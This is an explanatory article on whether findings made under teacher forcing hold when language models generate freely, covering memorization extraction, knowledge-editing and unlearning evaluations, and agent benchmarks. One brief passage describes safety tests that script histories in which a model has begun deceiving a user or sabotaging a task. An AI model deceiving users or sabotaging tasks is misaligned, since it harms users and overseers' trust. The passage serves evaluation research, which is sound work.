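# Do findings made under teacher forcing hold when a language model generates freely?

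## What teacher forcing and free generation are

Teacher forcing and free generation are two ways of running a language model. Under teacher forcing, the model receives a finished text and predicts each piece of it from the pieces before. In free generation, the model continues a text by itself, and each new piece depends on the ones it has already produced. Much of what researchers know about language models comes from teacher forcing, but nearly everyone who uses a model uses free generation. Whether a finding from one holds in the other depends on how these models compute.

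### Tokens, prefixes and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts each token from the prefix, which is all the tokens before it, by assigning every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the prefix "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

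The network computes a raw score for each token (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for these four), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software outside the network then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prefix always leads to the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the softmax, the scores can be divided by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

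In free generation, the model computes a distribution over the next token, and the software draws a token from it and adds it to the prefix. The model then computes the next distribution from the longer prefix. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

### One sentence, run both ways

Suppose the supplied text is "So long and thanks for all the fish" and each word is one token. The table shows both procedures from the fifth word on, for a case in which the model happens to sample "the" during free generation.

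| | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| First prefix | So long and thanks for | So long and thanks for |
| Probabilities | all 0.44, the 0.33, your 0.15, that 0.08 | the same |
| Token added | "all", from the supplied text | "the", from a random draw |
| Second prefix | So long and thanks for all | So long and thanks for the |
| Probabilities | the 0.77, your 0.17, our 0.04, of 0.02 | a different distribution |

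In the teacher-forced column, the model's predictions don't affect the prefixes it receives. Its score is about 0.82 for "all" (the negative logarithm of 0.44) and about 0.26 for "the". The second prefix would have been the same even if the model had given "all" a probability of one in a million. Jurafsky and Martin define teacher forcing as always giving the model the correct history, whatever it would have guessed.

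In free generation at a temperature of 1, the model samples "all" with probability 0.44. Otherwise, it continues from a prefix that differs from the supplied sentence. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the chance that the model reproduces both "all" and "the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about a third. Over a response of several hundred tokens, an exact match with someone else's wording becomes very unlikely unless the context nearly determines the wording.

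Chatbots ordinarily use both procedures. According to lecture slides from ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague, the software first feeds the user's prompt through the network in parallel and ignores the predictions there, then feeds generated tokens back in.

### Where teacher forcing came from, and why people use it

The idea of correcting a predictor at every step is older than the name "teacher forcing". In a guessing game that Claude Shannon described in 1951, a player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and learns the right letter after each wrong guess, so later guesses never build on a mistake. The name comes from Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one time step to the next, and some of them take their own earlier output as input. Williams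 and Zipser described replacing that output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", wherever one exists. Their passage, quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, describes the technique as already in frequent use. By 2016 researchers were treating teacher forcing and free generation as distinct modes of one network. *Professor Forcing* (2016), for example, proposed a training method meant to make a network's outputs and internal dynamics indistinguishable between the two modes.

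Transformers, which have mostly replaced recurrent networks, added speed as a strong practical reason for teacher forcing. A language-model transformer applies a causal mask, which blocks each position from using information at later positions. When the whole text exists in advance, the hardware can process all positions at once. A 1,000-token response takes one pass through the network under teacher forcing and about 1,000 successive passes in free generation. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of video models that generate one stretch after another, gives the same reason for using teacher forcing in those models.

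Supplied text also gives every position a fixed target. During training, the loss at each position is the negative log probability of the token that comes next in the text, so no one has to judge whether another continuation was equally good. Evaluators like supplied text for much the same reason. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the evaluator joins a question to a reference answer, runs the model once over both, and records its prediction at every position of the answer. The score is repeatable because nothing is sampled, whereas two sampled answers to the same question may not have a sentence in common.

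### The same tokens give the same activations

For each token, a transformer computes a series of vectors, layer by layer, called activations or hidden states. In a causal transformer, the activations at any position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses this property in a method for recovering text from activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) notes that, as a result, one pass over a text determines the activations at every position.

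Nothing in the architecture records where a token came from. For each position, the first layer receives a vector that encodes the token and its position. Attention then mixes in information from the same position and earlier ones, and a second step transforms each position separately. Later layers repeat this pattern. The random draw happens after the network has finished computing, and only the identity of the chosen token returns to the network. That identity would be the same if a researcher had typed the token.

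So with the same weights and the same tokens, a causal transformer computes the same activations and the same next-token distribution whether it sampled the tokens or somebody supplied them. (Hardware rounds sums differently when it adds the numbers in a different order, so the match may fail in the last decimal places.)

If a model generating a sentence has an internal plan for how it will end, replaying the same tokens rebuilds that plan. The plan consists of activations at earlier positions, which depend only on the tokens. For the same reason, a model that can distinguish its own text from inserted text must do so from the tokens themselves, perhaps because the inserted ones were improbable in context.

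Interpretability researchers use this equivalence for convenience. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, first has the model generate an answer, then runs a teacher-forced pass over the prompt and answer together to collect the activations. The model wrote the answer, even though the second pass supplies it as input. How tokens enter the network is therefore separate from who wrote them, and only who wrote them can change a result, by changing which tokens the network processes.

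Replaying a text is equivalent to generating it only if the replay includes all the same tokens. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, a block of hidden instructions that the software places before the user's words. Jurafsky and Martin cite one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that is 1,700 words long. A researcher who replays only the visible conversation therefore gives the model a different prefix. The equivalence also does not hold for models such as BERT that use the words on both sides of a position, because each new token changes the activations of the earlier ones.

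Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in a standard causal transformer, any two different prefixes give different activations at their last token. This holds with probability one if the weights start from an ordinary random initialization and training takes a finite number of gradient steps. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same input vector. Changing a comma a thousand tokens back therefore changes the current token's activations. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the change, so it could be too small to affect any prediction. Researchers have to measure whether a change of prefix matters to a particular finding.

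### Two averages of one function

It follows that a finding from teacher forcing can fail in free generation for only two reasons: the prefixes differ, or the setup around the model differs. A little notation makes the first reason precise. Let f(h) be whatever a researcher measures at a prefix h, for instance how spread out the next-token distribution is, or how much the output changes when the researcher switches off one component. Let S(h) be the share of prefix h among the supplied prefixes, and M(h) its share among the prefixes the model reaches when it generates. Then:

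average over supplied prefixes = Σ S(h) · f(h)

average over the model's own prefixes = Σ M(h) · f(h)

where each sum runs over all prefixes. The function f is the same in both lines, and only the weights on the prefixes change. Subtracting gives the error a researcher makes by reporting the first average as if it were the second:

gap = Σ [M(h) − S(h)] · f(h)

The gap is zero if the two sets of prefixes have the same distribution or if f takes the same value at every prefix. It cannot exceed the range of f (its largest value minus its smallest) multiplied by half the sum of the absolute differences between M and S. As an invented example, suppose a measurement is right 90% of the time at prefixes without mistakes and 50% of the time at prefixes that contain one. It scores 90% on clean reference answers. If 30% of the model's own prefixes contain a mistake, the change in prefixes alone lowers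 the score to 78%.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) sets up learning theory for these models in a similar way. It uses the same next-token function in both the training loss and the test loss. The training loss checks each prediction on a reference prefix, while the test loss applies the function repeatedly to its own output and checks only the final token. As these losses also show, a prediction can be scored against "the correct next token" only where a reference text specifies one, and the supplied sentence specifies none after "So long and thanks for the". A researcher using such a score needs a new f before comparing the two averages.

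Sampling settings don't change f(h) if f describes activations, but they do change M, because a model at a temperature of 0.1 reaches different prefixes from one at 1. They also change behavior at a single prefix. The same activations yield "all" 44% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 95% of the time at 0.1. Chat templates (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), hidden reasoning and the output of tools such as web search are part of the prefix, because the model processes them as tokens. A researcher who compares only the visible text will miss them.

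### Names for the two kinds of text

The terms for the two kinds of prefix come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. On-policy text is text that the model under study sampled in that context, while off-policy text comes from a person, another model, or the same model in another context. G. and Lindsey (2026) use the terms this way in *From Simulation to Enaction*, when they compare a model's own responses with web text and with other models' responses. They also study prefills, which are pieces of text that someone else places in the model's own turn, such as the first sentence of an answer, and that the model then continues. The prefix after a prefill starts off-policy and then includes more and more of the model's own text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) makes a related distinction between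 activations on a prompt, which arise from a fixed outside context, and activations during generation, when the model produces more and more of its own context.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on reference prefixes and having it generate from its own. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the worry that a small early error leads to prefixes unlike those in training, where further errors are more likely. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice.

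### The findings at stake

Several kinds of finding depend on supplied text. The simplest are scores, such as the probability a model gives to a reference answer. Others come from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If people wrote the training statements, the probe's accuracy is an average over human-written prefixes. Researchers who study circuits try to find which of a network's components together carry out a task, often by measuring the components' effect on one token at the end of a hand-made prompt.

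In studies of edited reasoning, a researcher alters a step in a model's written reasoning and records whether the answer changes. The model may almost never write the altered step on its own. Some safety tests script a whole history in which the model appears to have already begun to deceive a user or sabotage a task, then count how often it continues. This count can accurately measure f at the scripted prefixes. To estimate the rate of misbehavior in deployment, an evaluator would also need M, which is how often the model reaches prefixes like these on its own.

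## Sorting claims that carry over exactly from claims that need a test

Anyone who wants to rely on a teacher-forced result should first write down the claim, the prefixes it was measured on, and the prefixes it has to cover. If the two sets of prefixes match, and the software and settings match too, the claim carries over exactly. Otherwise it needs a test, even if it sounds plausible.

A claim about memorization needs to state the length of the prefix the model was given. "Llama 3.1 70B has memorized most of *Beloved*" is too vague to sort because it leaves this out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of a book lies within 50-token passages that a model would reproduce word for word at least once in a thousand tries. For *Beloved*, the figure was about 12.5% when they gave the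 model the preceding 50 tokens of the novel, and nearly 80% when they gave it the preceding 800.

### The probability of one given text

The clearest exact case is the probability that a model, given a prompt x, generates one particular text. For a text of three tokens, the chain rule of probability gives:

P(y₁ y₂ y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x y₁) · P(y₃ | x y₁ y₂)

In free generation, the model can complete this text only if the software has drawn y₁ and then y₂, so the only prefixes that matter are x, x y₁ and x y₁ y₂. Teacher forcing on the same text supplies exactly those prefixes, so one pass through the network gives every factor of the text's probability without sampling.

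Suppose the three factors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product, p, is 0.01, so at a temperature of 1 the model produces the text once in 100 tries on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 tries, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. A 95% chance takes about 300 tries.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used this formula to measure privacy risk by calculating how many attempts a user would need to get a model to reproduce a piece of its training data, such as a phone number. They checked the calculation against real generation by having Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The rate of matches agreed with the probability computed from a single query.

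Cooper and colleagues applied the same calculation to whole books, sliding a window along the text ten characters at a time. A 50-token passage is unlikely to get a high probability by accident. Even if a model gives every token a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is only about 0.5%. Yet 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lies in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time, given the 50 tokens before them. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the share is 0.12%.

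These percentages hold exactly for a person who types in 50 tokens of the book and samples with the same settings. They don't show that the model can write out the whole book, because after the first passage it would be continuing its own text, including any mistakes. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment. They gave the model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue 50 tokens at a time using beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one it finds. The model produced a near-exact copy of the novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, although the researchers inserted the next chapter heading when the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. They describe the case as extreme and unlike most of the books they tested, so passage-level figures for another book don't show whether the model can write out that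 book.

### From one text to many

Most questions about behavior concern a large set of texts. A model can refuse a request, or answer it correctly, in many different wordings. The probability of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that show it. Teacher forcing can give the exact probability of any one of those texts, but there are usually far too many to score them all.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probability of generating a passage exactly can be much lower than the probability of generating it nearly verbatim. Llama 1 13B reproduces one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 0.143. Including two near-copies raises the total to 0.358, and other near-copies may add more. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion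 texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places.

Sampling avoids the listing problem but takes a lot of compute for rare behaviors. By their estimate, measuring a probability of 0.001 reliably takes about 100,000 samples. Their alternative uses beam search to find the most probable near-copies and adds up their exact probabilities, which takes about as much compute as 20 samples. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound. This works well for memorized text because a few wordings account for much of the probability. It would work less well for refusals, where the probability is probably spread over many more wordings.

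### Why averages need a test

The previous section showed that the error from carrying over an average is at most the range of the measurement multiplied by the total variation between M and S, the two distributions of prefixes. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between each prefix's probabilities under M and S. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

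Total variation over whole texts is hard to measure directly, but a researcher can bound it from differences at single tokens. Let s(v | h) be the probability that the source of the supplied text writes token v after prefix h, and m(v | h) the probability that the model does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at h is:

KL(h) = Σ s(v | h) · ln [ s(v | h) / m(v | h) ]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The probability of a text is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio between two such probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaged over texts from the source, this gives the chain rule for KL divergence: if both start from the same prompts, the divergence between whole texts equals the sum of the average divergences at each position. If the average is at most δ at every position, T tokens give at most Tδ. Pinsker's inequality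 then turns the total into a bound on total variation:

total variation ≤ √(Tδ / 2)

At 0.001 nats per token over 200 tokens, the total is 0.2 nats and the bound is √0.1, or about 0.32. A probe with 90% accuracy on the supplied text could have accuracy as low as 58% on the model's own text. The bound is even less informative for rare behaviors, because one that never occurred after the supplied prefixes could occur up to 32% of the time after the model's own.

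A divergence of 0.001 nats per token is very small. The AI company Thinking Machines measured about that much between two copies of one model in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Such differences arise in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own samples, because one program usually generates the text and another computes the updates, and the two round their sums differently. Text by another author will normally diverge from the model far more. The bound reaches 1, and so excludes nothing, once the total divergence reaches 2 nats. That takes 2,000 tokens at 0.001 nats each, 200 at 0.01, and 20 at 0.1.

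*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same square-root bound to improve on older guarantees for reinforcement learning. For responses of 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the classical formula allows an error of 1,677 in a reward that can't exceed 1. The paper's best bound for a comparable case is 4.1, which is much smaller but still above the maximum reward.

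When a source differs from the model sharply but rarely, another bound can be tighter than the one from KL divergence. According to *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), total variation between whole texts is at most the sum of the average total variations at single tokens. Suppose the source and the model agree everywhere except at one prefix in a thousand, where the divergence is 5 nats. Over 200 tokens, the KL bound on total variation is about 0.71, while the token-by-token bound is at most 0.2. The token-by-token bound also still applies under greedy decoding, where the KL divergence is infinite if the supplied text contains a token that greedy decoding would never pick.

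Neither bound is of much use for human-written text, because nobody knows the writer's next-token probabilities. The model's average loss on the text equals the writer's unpredictability plus the KL divergence, and the loss alone doesn't separate them. An average measured on human-written text may still hold for text the model generates, since the measurement may hardly vary from prefix to prefix, but only a measurement on the model's own text can establish that.

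### Reweighting supplied text

Importance weighting corrects the average over supplied texts without generating new ones. It gives each supplied text y the weight w(y) = M(y) / S(y), its probability under the model divided by its probability under the source. Texts that the model is more likely to produce than the source is therefore count for more. If the source can produce everything the model can, the weighted average is correct in expectation. The method requires the source's probabilities, so it works for text from another language model but not for text from a person.

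The trouble is that a few texts soon carry nearly all the weight. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses a standard measure of this, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of texts when all weights are equal, and falls toward 1 when one text dominates. Suppose the logarithm of the probability ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 at each token, and the tokens are independent. The variance is then 0.25 per token, or 25 over 100 tokens. If the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution with variance σ², the effective share of the sample is e^(−σ²), which here is e⁻²⁵, or about one in 70 billion. The effective share falls to half in less than three tokens.

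Real weights can behave worse than this formula predicts. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small model on text from an out-of-date copy of itself, using importance weights to correct for the difference. The correction failed at the step where the effective share fell below one half. This was three steps earlier than the normal distribution predicted, because extreme ratios were more common than under that distribution.

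Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried the method on a realistic evaluation problem, ranking other setups using only existing responses from Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 prompts. They computed the weights by teacher forcing. The effective share was 0.6% when only the system prompt changed and 0.7% for a larger Llama model. The weighted estimates put pairs of setups in the right order 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective share above 80% but the accuracy only to 47%, since smoothing doesn't replace responses missing from the sample. Scoring newly generated responses, with a correction for the automatic judge's errors, gave 94% accuracy.

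Clipping or smoothing the weights reduces noise but adds bias. Reinforcement learning often weights each token separately, which avoids the enormous products. However, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a ratio for one token corrects the next-token distribution at the current prefix but not the distribution of prefixes. For a researcher who can run the model, sampling fresh text is almost always better.

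### Setup differences that break exact claims

Even the probability of one given text is exact only for the setup used to compute it, and sampling settings are the easiest part of that setup to overlook. Many systems truncate the distribution before drawing a token. Top-k sampling, for instance, keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If k is 2 in the earlier example, the probability of "all" after "So long and thanks for" rises from 0.44 to 0.57, and any text that continues with "your" becomes impossible. The calculation has to apply the temperature and truncation used in generation at every token.

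Decoding choices can reverse a conclusion. Hayes and colleagues describe a training passage for which Pythia 12B ranks the correct token first 36 times in a row, then second. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token at that point and never reproduces the passage, while top-k sampling with k = 40 reproduces it 16% of the time. On a set of 10,000 emails, greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo for any number of attempts.

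The prefix itself may also have changed, if the replay leaves out the chat template or the model's reasoning. Removed reasoning is the bigger problem. A reasoning model first samples some reasoning r and then an answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) · P(answer | question, r)

where the sum runs over every possible r. A researcher who places the answer directly after the question computes a single conditional probability with no reasoning in the prefix, a situation that the deployed model may never be in.

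Li, Zhou and Lan warn that converting sampled tokens to text and back may yield different tokens, so they recommend passing on the token IDs instead. The same string can usually arise from several token sequences, so the product of the token probabilities in one sequence is only a lower bound on the string's probability. Some inference engines report probabilities that don't match the distribution they sampled from, for example because they recorded the probabilities before truncating the distribution.

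Finally, the rounding differences mentioned in the previous section can grow into different texts. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, where every response should be the same, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because the number of requests that the server handled at once varied, which affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When the company kept that order constant, all 1,000 responses were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

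The probabilities of a few tokens can differ by much more than we would expect from rounding. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared two engines running the same weights on the same tokens. The average gap in probability was small, but the largest gaps reached 1.0, meaning one engine treated a token as certain and the other as impossible. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, are especially prone to this because a tiny numerical change can send a token to a different expert.

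A simple check catches most of these problems. The researcher samples some responses in the deployment setup, saves the token numbers and their probabilities, and replays the responses under teacher forcing. The two sets of probabilities should agree almost everywhere. Landesberg and Narayan's experiment included a version of this check, a second run of the same model with the same prompt. Its weights should all have been 1, giving an effective share of 100%, but the share was 26%. They suspect mismatched tokens and nondeterminism in the company's servers, among other causes. When rounding is the only cause, deterministic software can remove the disagreement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used engine, and reports that two separate training runs produced identical curves.

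### Claim types and their tests

The table assumes the setup has passed this check. "Exact" means the result holds in free generation whenever the model has the same prefix.

| Claim from supplied text | What carries over | Test for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Activations or next-token probabilities at a given prefix | Exact | None |
| Probability of generating one given text | Exact for the stated sampling settings | None; a few hundred samples can confirm a large value |
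| Probability of a behavior with many possible wordings | A lower bound, from the wordings listed | Sample responses and count |
| Some prefix exists that triggers a behavior | Exact, as a claim of existence | Estimate how often the model reaches such prefixes |
| Average score on reference answers, including token-level scores for edited facts | Only the score on those answers | Have the model write its own answers and grade them |
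| Error rate at a given length | Only the rate after supplied prefixes | Generate to that length and count errors |
| Average property of activations | Only the average over those texts | Recompute it on the model's own responses |
| Accuracy of a probe | Only the accuracy on those texts | Label the model's own responses and score the probe on them |
| Effect of steering or of switching off a component | Exact for the next token at the tested prefix | Generate whole responses with and without the change |
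| Effect of an altered reasoning step | The effect of that exact wording in that place | Resample from the same point and compare |
| Rate of misbehavior after a scripted history | The rate after that history, within sampling error | Estimate how often deployment leads to similar histories |

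## Scoring answers without feeding the model the reference

Suppose an evaluator asks a model which city a company is headquartered in. The reference answer is "New York City", with one token per word, but the model would generate "Boston" on its own. A teacher-forced test checks whether the model's most probable token matches the reference token at each position.

| Answer tokens supplied so far | Model's top token | Reference token | Match |
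|---|---|---|---|
| none | Boston | New | no |
| New | York | York | yes |
| New York | City | City | yes |

The model scores 67%, or two tokens of three, on a question it would answer completely wrong when generating freely. The two matches show only that it can complete a familiar name, which it could do after almost any question.

All of this inflation comes from tokens after the first mistake. Until then, the model sees the same prefixes under teacher forcing and greedy decoding, so it produces the same tokens. A model that matches every reference token under teacher forcing will also produce the reference under greedy decoding, so the score is inflated only through partial credit for answers that contain a mistake.

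Even a complete match doesn't show that the model would stop where the reference does. The reference supplies the answer's length as well as its words. Here it has three tokens, so the evaluator checks only three positions, and a model that would continue "New York City, the capital of Canada" gets full marks.

### Knowledge editing under two kinds of scoring

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model without retraining it, usually by altering a small set of weights or adding a small module. Researchers have commonly scored edits by teacher forcing and reported near-perfect results. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such results hold when the edited model answers freely. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and tested each model on the questions it got wrong before editing. Their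 evaluation framework, WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding"), changes four parts of the older scoring.

| Part | Older scoring | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | The question with task instructions |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation, with greedy decoding |
| End of the answer | The reference's length | A stop token, such as a full stop or line break |
| Grading | Share of tokens that match | Another language model as judge, or exact match |

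Six editing methods applied to Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 38.5% under WILD and 96.8% under the older scoring. The questions were the same, so harder questions can't explain the gap.

The older scoring also ranked the methods in the wrong order. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, scored 98.3% under the older scoring and 1.2% under WILD. ROME, which rewrites weights at a place chosen with the help of causal tracing, scored 95.5% under the older scoring and 58.5% under WILD.

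### How much of the gap belongs to teacher forcing

To separate the four parts, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and five methods on Llama 3 8B. Averaging their results over the five methods gives the rows below, each of which keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | Average | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Older scoring | 97% | |
| With task instructions | 80% | 17 |
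| With free generation | 61% | 19 |
| With a language model as judge | 54% | 7 |
| With natural stopping | 34% | 20 |

Teacher forcing in the narrow sense accounts for 19 of the 63 points. The reference's length accounts for another 20, so supplying the reference explains about three fifths of the gap. Most of the loss from instructions comes from GRACE, whose score fell from 99.8% to 41.2%. The other four methods lost about 6 points on average.

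These shares depend on the prompt. When the prompt is only the question, switching to free generation lowers the score by only 4 points, while letting the output run until it stops naturally lowers it by 61. The edit used that same question, so the model usually reproduces the target and then keeps generating text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the target "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

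The first model gives the correct fact but keeps generating, while the second contradicts its own answer. A single score doesn't distinguish these failures. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) makes a related complaint, that such evaluations often let a model write up to 512 tokens when the target usually has fewer than five. The 34% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a user would get a clean, correct answer, but it probably underestimates how often the model learned the new fact.

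Real systems would need many edits, and the methods themselves fail when edits accumulate. After 1,000 sequential edits, the average score under WILD was 9.3% across three models. A fine-tuning method called FT-M scored 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. Scores under teacher forcing also collapsed, but less severely, to averages between 37% and 49%. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, later batches damaged the facts that earlier ones had added.

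Some newer papers have changed their scoring in response. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate freely, but only up to the target's length, and gives credit for each matching token. The model is no longer given the reference words, but the score still misses anything it would have written past that length.

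### Whether unrelated facts stay intact

A good edit also leaves other facts unchanged, which researchers call locality. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* examined the usual teacher-forced test of locality on 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard editing dataset. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B Instruct's own answers agreed with the reference on only 33% of the questions. Its teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. Because the score is nearly the same whether or not the model answers correctly on its own, it is a poor way to detect lost knowledge. The scores are so close because, as with "New York City", once the evaluator supplies "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow, whatever the question was.

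The test can miss severe damage. After 2,000 edits with the RLedit method, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%, yet the model's top choice for the first token of its answer had changed on more than 98% of the questions. With another method, PMET, accuracy rose to 47.8% although the top choice had changed on 87%. Rankings of ten methods by reference-based scores were almost unrelated between two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.10 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

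The study's alternative needs no reference answers. It compares the model's next-token distributions at the end of the question before and after editing, using either KL divergence or the overlap between their most probable tokens. With this method, the rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.82. Users also supply the question in deployment, so the measurement applies there exactly for the same prompt. However, it covers only the first token of the answer, and a change there may be harmless if the model has merely started its sentence differently.

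### Option probabilities and written answers

Multiple-choice tests often involve no generation. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. Cloze scoring appends each option to the question and compares the options' log-probabilities. Lettered scoring lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and takes the letter with the highest probability after "Answer:".

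Lettered scoring assumes that the model is about to give a letter, but a chat model may begin with "Sure" or refuse. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter at the first token with the choice in the written answer for six chat models. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed up to 66% of the time on questions from opinion surveys and 51% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its MMLU score was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer, so scoring without generation made the model look worse.

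The problem persists in newer software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same weights on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave accuracies between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth, which compared the answer letters at the first position after a chat template, gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Since the weights were the same, the drop must come from the scoring method. Presumably the model would not have started its turn with the answer letter.

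### One output or many

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data. Evaluators often test these methods by measuring the likelihood of a reference answer or by checking the model's greedy output. The likelihood covers only the reference wording, so a method can lower it while leaving paraphrases likely. Greedy output is generated freely, but it is only one of the many texts that a deployed model could sample.

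Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that earlier researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The unlearning seemed to have worked under greedy decoding. They then sampled answers and counted those that contained the relevant keyword. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%.

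An upper bound is not an estimate, and it depends on the number of samples. If none of n samples leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is:

bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Twenty clean samples give a bound of 14%, and 1,024 give 0.3%. Greedy output can still reflect the average. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, Scholten and colleagues found that the average over samples matched the greedy score for two of the unlearning methods, although individual samples varied widely.

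A model sampled many times may eventually guess the answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. On TOFU, the unlearning method NPO scored 0.21 with one sample and 0.75 with 128. But a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten also rose, from 0.17 to 0.62. NPO exceeded this baseline by only 0.04 with one sample and 0.12 with 128. A model that never saw the data can therefore produce most of what looks like leaked knowledge at 128 samples.

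### Recorded steps and live tasks

For agents that operate a phone or a browser, actions take the place of tokens. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) defines offline evaluation as giving the agent the recorded history of a successful run and comparing the next action it predicts with the recorded one. This method hides any mistakes the agent would have made earlier, but it also marks down an agent that would have taken a different valid route.

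*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for several phone agents. One, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, matched 69.2% of recorded steps but completed only 16.4% of live tasks on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on working Android apps. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of supplied histories, because a task needs many correct steps in a row. If an agent had a 69.2% chance of getting each step right and its errors were independent, it would complete a five-step task only 16% of the time.

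Across agents, step accuracy on recorded histories explained 47% of the variation in live success. Lu and colleagues also scored agents with their own actions and reasoning kept in the history, stopping at the first mismatch with the recording. This score explained 93% of the variation. It also measures progress through whole tasks, so the change in history may not explain all of the improvement. In the same paper, reinforcement learning on recorded histories raised a model's step accuracy from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its live success only from 14.9% to 15.7%.

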